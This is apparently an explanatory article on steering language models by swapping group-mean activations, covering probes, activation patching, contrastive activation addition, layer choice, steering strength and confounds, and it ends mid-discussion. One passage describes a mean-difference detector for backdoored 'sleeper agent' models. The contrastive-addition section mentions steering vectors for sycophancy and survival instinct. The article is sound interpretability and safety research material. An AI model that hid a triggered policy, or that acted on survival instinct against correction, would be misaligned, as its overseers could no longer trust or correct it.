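# Steering a language model by swapping group-mean activations

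## Hidden states, group means and interventions

A mean swap edits a language model's internal state while the model is running. The experimenter collects two groups of inputs that differ in some property, such as English and German sentences, and averages the model's internal state over each group. On a new input from the first group, the experimenter subtracts the first average from the state and adds the second, and the model continues from the edited state. The prompt and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. When the swap works, the output is roughly what one would expect from an input in the second group.

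The method belongs to a family called activation steering, activation engineering or representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers on these methods and describes a common pattern, which is to find out how a model represents a concept and then alter that representation on new inputs. Researchers do this both to control models and as an experiment, because an edit that changes the output in the predicted way is evidence that the edited part affects the output.

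### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. To process a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, called its embedding. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, each embedding has 1,600 entries. The row of embeddings, one per token position, then passes through a stack of layers.

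A layer does two things. Its attention part moves information between positions: for each position it computes weights over that position and the ones before it, and adds in a mix of their contents according to those weights. That is how the position of "in" comes to hold something about the Eiffel Tower. The other part, a small network known as a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector already there instead of overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer $\ell$ as

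$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum halfway through the layer, after attention and before the MLP. (They leave out a normalisation step that rescales what each part receives.) Working the equation back to the first layer gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big),$$

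so the state at any depth is the embedding $h_0$ plus everything that the layers so far have added. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value at one token position after one layer is a hidden state; many papers say "activation" for the same thing.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. For this prompt, "Paris" should have one of the highest probabilities. To produce longer text, the program running the model picks a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process.

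Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so adding a vector is a natural way to edit that state. If an experimenter adds a vector after layer 10, it stays in the sum, and layers 11 onward compute with it unless one of them adds something that cancels it. The edit can also affect later positions, since they attend to the edited one.

### Groups and their means

A group is a set of inputs that share some property. Call it $A$, with members $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and fix a layer $\ell$ and a token position $t$. The group mean is the average hidden state at that place:

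$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell^{t}(x_i).$$

Prompts differ in length, so "position" usually means a role, such as the last token of the prompt. Some studies pool all positions instead. Either way, the mean is a vector with the same dimension as a hidden state, so one can add it to a hidden state or subtract it. The group's hidden states are scattered around the mean, which need not match the state of any actual input.

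With two groups, the source group $A$ (whose property the edit should remove) and the target group $B$ (whose property it should put in), the mean difference is $\mu_B - \mu_A$. Some papers instead match each input in $A$ with a partner in $B$, subtract within each pair and average the results. The arithmetic comes to the same thing:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_\ell^{t}(x_i^B) - h_\ell^{t}(x_i^A)\big) = \mu_B - \mu_A.$$

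Pairing changes the choice of inputs. Two groups of matched prompts are similar in most respects other than the property being studied, which may not be true of two groups from unrelated sources.

### Reading a state and editing it

Experimenters can easily read information from hidden states with a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. They train the probe on labelled examples without changing the model. The difference between two mean hidden states can serve the same purpose. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears and then follow a hidden harmful policy. To get the detector's direction, MacDiarmid and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden state for prompts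 in which the assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and the average for prompts in which it answers "no". Projecting new hidden states onto that direction separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, where AUROC is the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random ordinary one.

Even if a probe accurately detects a model's bad behaviour from a direction in its hidden states, that does not show that the behaviour runs through that direction. A hidden state can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe would find it just as easily. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with the property, or its success may owe more to its own capacity than to the state. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites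 figures from Voita and Titov (2020), whose probes at one layer reached 97.5% accuracy on a real linguistic task and 91.9% on a control task with random labels. A measure of how much description the probe needed separated the tasks far better, at 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control. Better probes of this kind settle whether the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

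To find out whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect in its hidden state, one has to change the state and watch the output, because the probe's accuracy would be the same even if no later layer used the property. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) formalize such interventions in *Causal Abstraction*, which treats a network as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the others. A hard intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a constant, and the network recomputes everything downstream. Since the input and weights stay fixed, any change in the output must come through that variable. Adding a vector to a hidden state is slightly different, because the original computation still runs and the edit modifies its result. Geiger and colleagues widen their definition to cover such edits.

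One early family of interventions started from probes. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the experimenter removes from the hidden state its component along the probe's direction $w$,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and measures how the model's predictions change. (In practice they train a probe, project its direction out and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.) The results do not all point one way. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that a 2018 study of subject–verb agreement altered hidden states with the help of a probe and concluded that probes can identify features the model actually uses. Elazar and colleagues, removing properties such as parts of speech, concluded that probes do not always do so. A null result is hard to interpret here, since the model may hold a second copy of the information that the projection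 missed.

Barez and colleagues stress that an edit which steers behaviour is evidence of causal influence, but that it may have altered several features at once or worked through a pathway the model does not normally use.

### Activation patching

The simplest edit to describe is activation patching, which copies an entire hidden state from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

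*PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with two prompts and three passes through the model. In the first pass, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter stores the hidden states. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites the hidden state at one chosen layer and position with the stored one from the Eiffel Tower run. The remaining layers run as usual. If the output moves toward "Paris", the copied state carried enough of the difference between the two prompts to change the answer. Researchers repeat the third pass over many layers and positions to find which ones carry that information, and usually score each patch by how far the logits shift from one answer to the other.

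An intervention could in principle shift the output just by disturbing the model's activations. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) tests for this. It copies a hidden state from a run in which the model reasons step by step into a run in which it must answer the same question directly. For the patches that worked, it then replaces the copied vector with vectors of the same length that point progressively further away from it, until the direction is random. If a random vector worked as well as the original, the state's content could not explain the shift.

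However, patching copies the entire hidden state. The state from the Eiffel Tower run holds whatever the model has computed at that position: perhaps the city, but also the country, the kind of building and the wording of that particular prompt. A successful patch therefore shows that something in the state determines the answer, but not which part. Averaging states over many prompts can be more selective, because details specific to one prompt tend to cancel out.

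### From word arithmetic to contrastive activation addition

The idea of changing a property by adding and subtracting vectors is older than the transformer. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained models that give each word a single fixed vector, and used those vectors to answer analogy questions. The vector for "biggest" minus the vector for "big" plus the vector for "small" should be close to the vector for "smallest". In a famous example, "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" is closest to "Queen". On a test of nearly 20,000 such questions, one of their models got 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the syntactic ones exactly right.

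The search excludes the words in the question, which affects the score because the nearest vector is often one of them. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, analysed the standard test and judged it flawed, but with better measures they still found real regularities in several popular sets of word vectors. In these tests, the experimenter looks up the neighbours of the edited vector, which is a sum of word vectors, and doesn't run a model onward from it.

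The use of group means began with multilingual BERT, a Google model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages to predict missing words. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) took 5,000 pairs of English and German sentences with the same meaning, computed the average difference between their vectors, and added it to each English sentence's vector. In all but the bottom layers, the German sentence nearest to the result was the correct translation more than half the time. This test compared vectors but did not change the model's computation. In the same year, *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) subtracted each language's mean from its hidden states to remove the language and keep the meaning, which is the first half of a swap. *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization* (2020) describes the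 full swap, which subtracts the mean of the original language and adds the mean of the target language.

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, then let the model run on from the shifted state. They fed in English sentences, added a multiple of the mean difference to every token's hidden state at a chosen layer, and looked at which tokens came out. The multiple is the steering strength, and a plain swap has strength 1. Their "convert rate" is the share of output tokens that belong to the target language's vocabulary, leaving aside tokens that both languages share. These are their figures for shifts at layer 10:

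| Shift | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 40% | 75% | 95% |
| English to Chinese | 48% | 90% | 99.5% |
| English to Greek | 62% | 99% | 100% |

The edit changed the language of the output, although at strength 1 fewer than half the tokens changed for German and Chinese. It was less successful at preserving the content. Many of the converted tokens were translations of the English words, but Liu and colleagues call the translation quality unacceptable, and their best score for word overlap with a German reference translation was about 12 out of 100.

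*It's not Greek to mBERT* (Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of shift to translate single words. The top-ranked word was the correct translation 10.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the word nearest to the unshifted vector. Prompting the model with a fill-in-the-blank sentence that named the word and the language gave 44.9%. The shift evidently missed much of the translation knowledge available to the model.

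In models that write text, the edit became a way to influence topic and tone. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used a single pair of contrasting prompts instead of groups. They ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first at a chosen layer. They then multiplied the difference by a strength and added it at the same layer while the model processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the edited model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In another test on GPT-2-XL, they subtracted the hidden state for a blank from the one for "weddings". Adding the resulting vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

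A single pair of prompts is a noisy source, however, because the difference between the two includes accidents of wording. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) therefore went back to averaging in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used hundreds of multiple-choice questions about a behaviour such as sycophancy or willingness to accept correction. Each question appeared twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the one that does not. They took the difference in hidden states at the answer letter, averaged it over all the questions, and added the result at every position after the user's prompt.

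Contrastive activation addition is still a standard method to test, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does. Its effects were uneven from the start. On Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, adding the vector for survival instinct at strength 1 raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.35 to 0.63 over 50 test questions. Adding the vector for sycophancy slightly lowered the probability of its own matching answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Both vectors came from the same recipe and the same layer. These results raise the question of when moving a hidden state from one group's average to another's changes the model's output.

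## How the swap is built

The arithmetic of a mean swap is simple. Most of the decisions come before it: which inputs go into the groups, and where in the model to make the edit. The full procedure is:

1. Choose a source group and a target group of inputs that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible.
2. Choose a layer and a token position.
3. Run the unedited model on every input in both groups and store the hidden state at that place.
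4. Average the stored states within each group to get $\mu_{\text{source}}$ and $\mu_{\text{target}}$.
5. Run the model on a new input from the source group. When the computation reaches the chosen place, subtract $\mu_{\text{source}}$ from the hidden state and add $\mu_{\text{target}}$.
6. Let the remaining layers run from the edited state, and read the output.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 on many inputs that played no part in the averages, and compare the results with those of the unedited model.

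Programmers usually carry out steps 3 and 5 with hooks, which are functions that run each time a chosen layer finishes and receive that layer's output. The blog post *Implementing activation steering* explains that one hook can save the output to a list, while another can add a vector to the output before it reaches the next layer. A hook that isn't removed stays active in later runs, including controls. Padding can also cause errors. Software that processes several prompts at once adds filler tokens to the shorter ones to make their lengths equal, and if the filler comes at the end, the "last token" of a short prompt is filler.

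No formula gives the best layer. According to *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), researchers typically choose it by trying candidates on held-out data. *Where to Steer* (2026) treats the best layer as varying between inputs and proposes predicting it from each input. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used layer 40 because a probe was accurate there and half the network came after it and could act on the edit. The study built its vector from half of 100 items and tested it on the other half. It also ran the test with the edit's strength set to zero, to measure any difference in output caused by the software rather than the edit.

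The last token of the prompt is a common position to use, since attention lets it collect information from all the tokens before it. Wehner and colleagues note that editing every token during generation can have more effect than editing a single token, but also does more harm to the model's other abilities.

### One formula, two readings

In symbols, step 5 is

$$h' = h - \mu_{\text{source}} + \mu_{\text{target}}.$$

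One can group the terms in two ways:

$$h' = \mu_{\text{target}} + (h - \mu_{\text{source}}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h + (\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}).$$

In the first version, the bracket is the input's offset from its group's average, and the swap adds that offset to the target group's average. In the second version, the bracket is the mean difference, which is the same vector for every source input.

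Suppose a hidden state had three entries instead of thousands, with $\mu_{\text{source}} = (10, 2, 1)$ and $\mu_{\text{target}} = (10, 5, 1)$. A new source input has the state $h = (10.4, 2.3, 3)$. Its offset is $(0.4, 0.3, 2)$, and adding this to the target mean gives

$$h' = (10.4,\ 5.3,\ 3).$$

Adding the mean difference $(0, 3, 0)$ to $h$ gives the same answer. Only the second entry changes, because the groups have the same average in the other two. The swap preserves the 3 in the last entry of $h$, which is unusual for either group and may encode some detail of this prompt.

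Applying the swap to the whole source group moves the group's average exactly onto $\mu_{\text{target}}$ and keeps the distances between its members the same. But the model might not produce every edited state by itself. For example, perhaps no real target input combines a 5.3 in the second place with a 3 in the third. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses a small hand-built circuit to show how this could mislead an experimenter. Adding the mean difference flips the circuit's decision, but only by switching on a unit that stays at zero for every natural input of both classes. The experimenter would then learn little from the flip about how the circuit normally decides.

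The first reading also suggests a refinement. If the target group is more spread out than the source group, one could stretch the offset before adding it:

$$h' = \mu_{\text{target}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{target}}}{\sigma_{\text{source}}} \odot (h - \mu_{\text{source}}),$$

where $\sigma$ holds each entry's standard deviation within a group and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) uses this edit alongside the plain mean difference. With a spread of 0.5 in the source group and 1 in the target group, the offset of 0.3 in the example would become 0.6, and the second entry would end at 5.6. A plain swap ignores spread. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, measured it for toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B, a small Google model,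 and found that it does differ between the groups.

### A complete recipe

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) used a mean swap to test whether small networks had learned an abstract rule. Each prompt has five tokens. The first three follow an ABA or ABB pattern, and the last two start the same pattern again with new tokens. With words instead of the arbitrary symbols they used, "dog cat dog sun hat" should continue with "sun" (ABA), and "dog cat cat sun hat" with "hat" (ABB).

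The two groups use the same 500 pairs of tokens, each in both orders, so they differ only in the rule. This gives 1,000 prompts per rule. The edited position is the third token, where the two patterns first diverge. The main model has 12 layers and hidden states with 768 entries. Recording the state after every layer gives 12 pairs of means.

On a new ABA prompt, they add each layer's mean difference to the third token's hidden state, at all 12 layers in the same run. On an ABB prompt, they subtract it. For longer rules such as ABABA and ABABB, they edit the last token of the example instead, where those patterns diverge. One of their networks doesn't have a separate state for each position, so they add the mean difference to its entire hidden state.

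The test used 200 prompts per rule, made from fresh tokens. A prompt counts as flipped only if the model predicts the answer that the other rule would give. In the example, "hat" must replace "sun", and any other word counts as a failure. An edit that just broke the model would therefore score close to zero. The flip rate reached 100% for models trained on sufficiently varied data.

### Editing one layer or all of them

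Li and Webb describe their edit as exchanging the part of the state that encodes the rule while keeping the part that encodes the tokens, which is fair for an edit at one layer. But when they edit every layer in the same run, each edit stays in the residual stream and the next one is added to it.

In the earlier example, suppose the gap between the groups is $(0, 3, 0)$ after every layer and no layer reacts to the edit. The second entry starts at 2.3. The edit after layer 1 raises it to 5.3, the edit after layer 2 to 8.3, and the edit after layer 12 to 38.3, while the target group's mean is still 5.

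How many times the gap gets counted depends on where it arises. Write $g_k$ for the difference that layer $k$ itself contributes, so that the gap after layer $\ell$ is $d_\ell = g_1 + \dots + g_\ell$. Edits after all $L$ layers then add

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{L} (L-k+1)\, g_k.$$

A difference that arises in the first layer counts $L$ times, and one that arises in the last layer counts once. Li and Webb traced the detection of the rule to attention heads in the first layer, so their model is probably near the upper end. (The edit after layer 12 has no effect, since no later layer reads the third token's state. The most that any layer could receive is 11 gaps.)

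Real layers react to edits. If they respond as they would to a real difference between the groups, and in proportion to its size, then the first edit $d_1$ has already grown into $d_2$ by the time the second edit adds another $d_2$. After $\ell$ layers the shift is $\ell\, d_\ell$, which is still $\ell$ times the difference between the groups at that layer. But later layers may also counteract the edit, and the additions need not all point the same way. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a steering vector for each layer and found that when the shift from an early vector reached later layers, it was nearly perpendicular to those layers' own vectors. Twelve mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to a vector only about 3.5 times as long as one of them.

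Each layer also normalises its input before using it. This keeps the numbers in range, but an oversized shift can still make the rest of the state small by comparison. In the example, the ratio of the first entry to the length of the whole vector falls from 0.86 after one edit to 0.28 after eleven. Li and Webb's results are therefore good evidence that the mean differences control the answer, but not that a shift of one gap would be enough.

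Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, edited every layer without this build-up. Their prompts state, for instance, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask about one of them. They ran the model over the statements and stored the hidden states of all layers. From 500 samples, they estimated the mean difference between the states for countries in second place and those for countries in first place. They added this difference to the stored states for "France", subtracted it from those for "Thailand", and left the other stored states unchanged. Each edited state therefore moved by exactly one mean difference. The model then processed the question while attending to the stored states, and answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect.

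Another remedy is to measure the gaps one layer at a time. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate the edit for the first layer, then run the model with that edit in place before estimating the edit for the next layer. In the example, the first edit moves the source group's mean to $(10, 5, 1)$. If layer 2 adds no new difference, the remeasured gap to the target group is zero, so the second edit changes nothing.

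They report that measuring the gaps in sequence works better than measuring them all at once, though the advantage is small for plain mean shifts. They edited Gemma2-2B's attention outputs to reduce toxic text and used another language model as the judge. Toxicity fell from 13.3% to 5.6% with gaps measured all at once, and to 5.1% with gaps measured in sequence. The difference between those two results is smaller than the variation between runs. *TopoSteer* (2026) applies the same idea to the choice of layers. After each edit, its procedure records the states again and rescores the remaining layers before picking the next one.

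Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer a way to think about the double counting. They compare a model's hidden states with and without a steering instruction in the prompt. The difference at a given layer can mean everything that has built up so far ($d_\ell$), or only what that layer itself adds by reading the instruction ($g_\ell$). An edit at one layer should imitate $d_\ell$, while edits at all layers should each imitate that layer's $g_\ell$. Adding $g_\ell$ at every layer produces the full gap once, as long as the layers do not also react to the edits.

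Whether it is worth editing several layers varies from case to case. *First-Order Steering* (2026) reports how often models showed a requested style when steered at one layer and at all layers, with vectors derived from fine-tuned weights instead of group means:

| Model | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemma | 32.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral | 42.5% | 35.4% |

Editing more layers normally adds more in total, which could by itself explain a gain. To test this, *PIVOT* (2026) scaled up a single edit at layer 20 until it was as large as the usual edits at 12 layers combined. The 12 edits still worked better for every tutoring behaviour tested. One possible reason, given in *CircuitSteer* (2026), is that repeated edits stop later layers from compensating for earlier ones. However, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering several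 MLP layers at once often made the text incoherent or repetitive.

A single edit is sometimes enough. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of that state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They computed the mean difference in activations between the bit's two values, projected it onto a 16-dimensional subspace, and added the result once, at layer 12, to the token that recorded the bit. The model then applied the next move to the edited value in 80% of held-out cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces.

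The same researchers found the opposite on ordinary word tasks, such as translating from English to Spanish by following ten examples. They ran prompts with scrambled examples and replaced the final token's hidden state with the one from a matching prompt with correct examples. Replacing it at the chosen layer and every later layer produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Replacing it only at the chosen layer produced less than 2% of that improvement. A plausible explanation is that the fine-tuned model read the state from one token, whereas in the word tasks the later layers could still read the scrambled examples.

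### Steering strength

Multiplying the mean difference by a factor $\alpha$, the steering strength, gives

$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}).$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the edit changes nothing, at $\alpha = 1$ it is a plain swap, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the state away from the target. In the example, $\alpha = 2$ gives $(10.4, 8.3, 3)$, which is past the target group's average.

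Rodríguez and colleagues prefer to define strength as a blend between the original state and the fully edited one, $(1-\lambda)h + \lambda h'$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For a plain mean shift, this gives the same formula with the strength capped at 1. In their toxicity tests, the best setting for mean shifts was 1.0 in almost every case. When they took the vector from a classifier instead, the best factor ranged from 1 to 13, depending on the model and the part they edited. A mean difference has a natural unit, the distance between the groups, which a classifier's direction lacks. Rescaling the mean difference to length 1, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* does, also removes this unit, so readers need to check how each paper scaled its vector before comparing strengths.

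Large strengths eventually drown out the prompt. The simplest case is an edit just before the model computes its logits. Ignoring normalisation, the logits are a matrix $U$ times the hidden state, so the edited model's logits are

$$U h + \alpha\, U(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}).$$

Only the first term depends on the prompt. Suppose the prompt puts one token 5 points ahead of another, and the mean difference raises the second relative to the first by 2 points per unit of strength. At $\alpha = 1$ the first token still leads by 3. They tie at $\alpha = 2.5$, and at $\alpha = 10$ the second leads by 15 and would stay ahead on almost any prompt.

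*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses this behaviour for mean differences and recommends a two-step search. The experimenter first finds the strength at which the output degenerates, for example because the model ignores the prompt or puts all the probability on a few tokens, and then looks for the best value below it. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which tested strengths from 1 to 20, the intended trait became stronger and then weaker as the strength increased, while the coherence of the text fell throughout.

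At high strength, an edit can also steer the answer without recreating the state that the model normally reaches at that layer. In the word tasks above, Shih and colleagues tested a steering vector made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over 45 correct prompts. At the strength that worked best, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between a scrambled and a correct prompt in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. It achieved 54% of the improvement from copying the correct states at all later layers in Qwen, and 82% in Llama. When they shrank the vector to the natural size, its effect fell to 2% or less.

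### Related edits

Several other edits use the same two means or the line between them. Write $r = \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}$ for the mean difference, and

$$P(x) = \frac{x \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\, r$$

for the component of a vector $x$ along it. In the example, $r = (0, 3, 0)$ and $P(h) = (0, 2.3, 0)$.

Removing a direction means subtracting $P(h)$, as amnesic probing does with a probe's direction. The example state becomes $(10.4, 0, 3)$. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that zero has no special meaning here. The groups average 2 and 5 in the second entry, so a value of 0 is typical of neither. They found that removing a direction this way made one recurrent language model produce gibberish.

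Their alternative, affine concept editing, removes the component along $r$ and then puts a known amount back. They require the average edited state to match the source mean at $\alpha = 0$ and the target mean at $\alpha = 1$. The first condition means adding back $P(\mu_{\text{source}})$, and the second fixes the length of the steering vector as exactly that of $r$. The result is

$$h' = h - P(h) + P(\mu_{\text{source}}) + \alpha r.$$

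With $\alpha = 1$, affine concept editing changes the example state to $(10.4, 5, 3)$, whereas the mean swap gave $(10.4, 5.3, 3)$. The extra 0.3 is this input's own offset along the mean difference, which the swap keeps and affine concept editing removes.

Every edit in the table starts from the same state. When the edit copies a whole state, the donor is a target input with the state $(9.7, 5.2, 0.4)$.

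| Edit | New state | Result in the example | What it keeps of the input's state | What it destroys | Must it know the input's group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean swap | $h + r$ | (10.4, 5.3, 3) | The whole offset from the group mean | Nothing; subtracting $r$ restores the original | Yes, to choose the sign |
| Copying a whole state | the donor's state | (9.7, 5.2, 0.4) | Nothing | Everything, and it brings in the donor's details | No |
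| Replacing the state by the target mean | $\mu_{\text{target}}$ | (10, 5, 1) | Nothing | Every detail of the individual input | No |
| Adding a scaled difference to every input, here with $\alpha = 2$ | $h + \alpha r$ | (10.4, 8.3, 3) | The whole offset | Nothing, but the state may land short of the target or past it | No, but it also pushes inputs that need no edit |
| Removing a direction | $h - P(h)$ | (10.4, 0, 3) | Everything at right angles to $r$ | The position along $r$, including any level both groups share | No |
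| Affine concept editing with $\alpha = 1$ | $h - P(h) + P(\mu_{\text{target}})$ | (10.4, 5, 3) | Everything at right angles to $r$ | The input's own offset along $r$ | No |

These entries describe only the edited layer and position. Tokens elsewhere in the prompt keep their states, and later layers can still use those states. Destroying more of the original state doesn't necessarily make the edit less effective. When Shih and colleagues replaced the entire state with the target mean in their move-tracking task, the edit worked about as well as the narrower one.

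The choice of edit matters more in ordinary use, where an input's group is often unknown, than in a laboratory test, where the experimenter wrote the prompts and knows the group of each. For example, if an input already has the target property and its state is $(9.8, 5.1, 0)$, adding the mean difference moves it to $(9.8, 8.1, 0)$, well past its own group, while affine concept editing moves it only to $(9.8, 5, 0)$. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) compares a fixed push with a proportional one in work on sycophancy. The fixed push subtracts the same amount along a direction from every token's state, even when the unwanted signal is absent. The proportional push subtracts a share of each state's own component along that direction, so tokens without the signal hardly change. Other methods that Wehner and colleagues review first run a probe on the hidden state and edit only if the result indicates that the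 input needs it.

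## What cancels in the difference, and what does not

Subtracting one group mean from the other removes whatever the two have in common. Ideally, only the property of interest is left. In practice, the difference also contains every other way in which the two groups happen to differ. To see which parts survive, write the hidden state of an input $x$ from group $G$ as a sum:

$$h(x) = b + g_G + c(x) + w_G(x) + \varepsilon(x).$$

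- $b$ is the common part, which is the same for every input.
- $g_G$ is the group part, which is the same for every input in the group.
- $c(x)$ is the content part, the contribution of everything else about the input, such as its topic, its length or whether it is a question.
- $w_G(x)$ is the interaction, which is nonzero when the same content affects the state differently in the two groups.
- $\varepsilon(x)$ is noise that averages to zero in both groups.

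With bars for group averages, and $S$ and $T$ for source and target, the mean difference is

$$\mu_T - \mu_S = (g_T - g_S) + (\bar c_T - \bar c_S) + (\bar w_T - \bar w_S) + (\bar\varepsilon_T - \bar\varepsilon_S).$$

The common part $b$ cancels exactly for groups of any size. The first bracket is the part the experimenter wants. The content bracket is zero only if content has the same average effect in both groups, and the noise bracket shrinks as the groups grow.

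The split is partly a convention, because moving a vector from $b$ into both group parts changes no hidden state. Statisticians choose such splits using averages, in a method called analysis of variance. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, do this for whole texts, writing each hidden state as the sum of a global mean, the average effect of its position, the average effect of its text, and a remainder that holds the interactions. The text vectors cluster by topic, so two groups with different topics will have different means even if the experimenter meant to compare some other property.

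Position can have the same effect. If the source prompts are longer than the target prompts, their last tokens sit at later positions, and the mean difference includes the difference between those positions' vectors. How much this matters depends on the model. On ordinary web text, Song and Zhong found that the size of the position component, relative to the centred hidden states, was 0.84 in GPT-2 but only 0.14 in Llama 2. Turner and colleagues pad the shorter of their two contrasting prompts with spaces to make them the same length.

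### Uneven content and interactions

Suppose 80% of the source prompts and 20% of the target prompts are questions. Let $q$ be the change that being a question makes to the hidden state. The source mean then contains $0.8q$ and the target mean $0.2q$, so the mean difference contains $-0.6q$. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions won't shrink this term.

In the three-entry example, let the third entry be 5 for a question and 0 for a statement. The means become $(10, 2, 4)$ and $(10, 5, 1)$, and their difference is $(0, 3, -3)$. Half of its squared length now comes from the third entry, which is unrelated to the property. A swap takes a source question from $(10, 2, 5)$ to $(10, 5, 2)$, moving the third entry more than halfway to its value for a statement. It takes a source statement from $(10, 2, 0)$ to $(10, 5, -3)$, though no prompt in either group has a negative third entry. If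 the output changes, the experimenter cannot tell whether the second entry or the third caused the change.

Even when the content is balanced, the swap can shift prompts by the wrong amount if the property's effect depends on the content. Suppose the property raises the second entry by 4 in questions and by 2 in statements, and each group is half questions. The question vector cancels, and the mean difference in the second entry is 3, so the swap moves questions 1 too little and statements 1 too far. If the property instead raises the entry by 3 in questions and lowers it by 3 in statements, the two group means are identical and the swap does nothing, although a nonlinear classifier could still separate the groups perfectly.

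To look for interactions, one can compute the mean difference separately for questions and statements and compare the two. If they match, a single shift works for both. Feng and Steinhardt relied on such a shift when they added the same vector to the states of unrelated countries. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) examines how the model's current task and the current token combine. In long contexts, the two together account for most of the variance in hidden states. Because this variance includes any effect specific to a particular combination of task and token, the paper uses a separate analysis of variance to test whether the effects of task and token simply add.

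### Confounds in practice

An attribute that differs between the groups along with the intended property is a confound. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) steers an image generator by adding a mean difference to the numerical representation of the prompt. When the "young" prompts mostly described women and the "old" prompts mostly described men, moving along the age direction also changed the person's gender. For text, *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common differences between contrasting prompts.

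Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a confound to measure the damage it does. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the examples into five topic clusters. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single cluster. They computed each concept's steering vector by subtracting the average of all the concepts' means from that concept's own mean.

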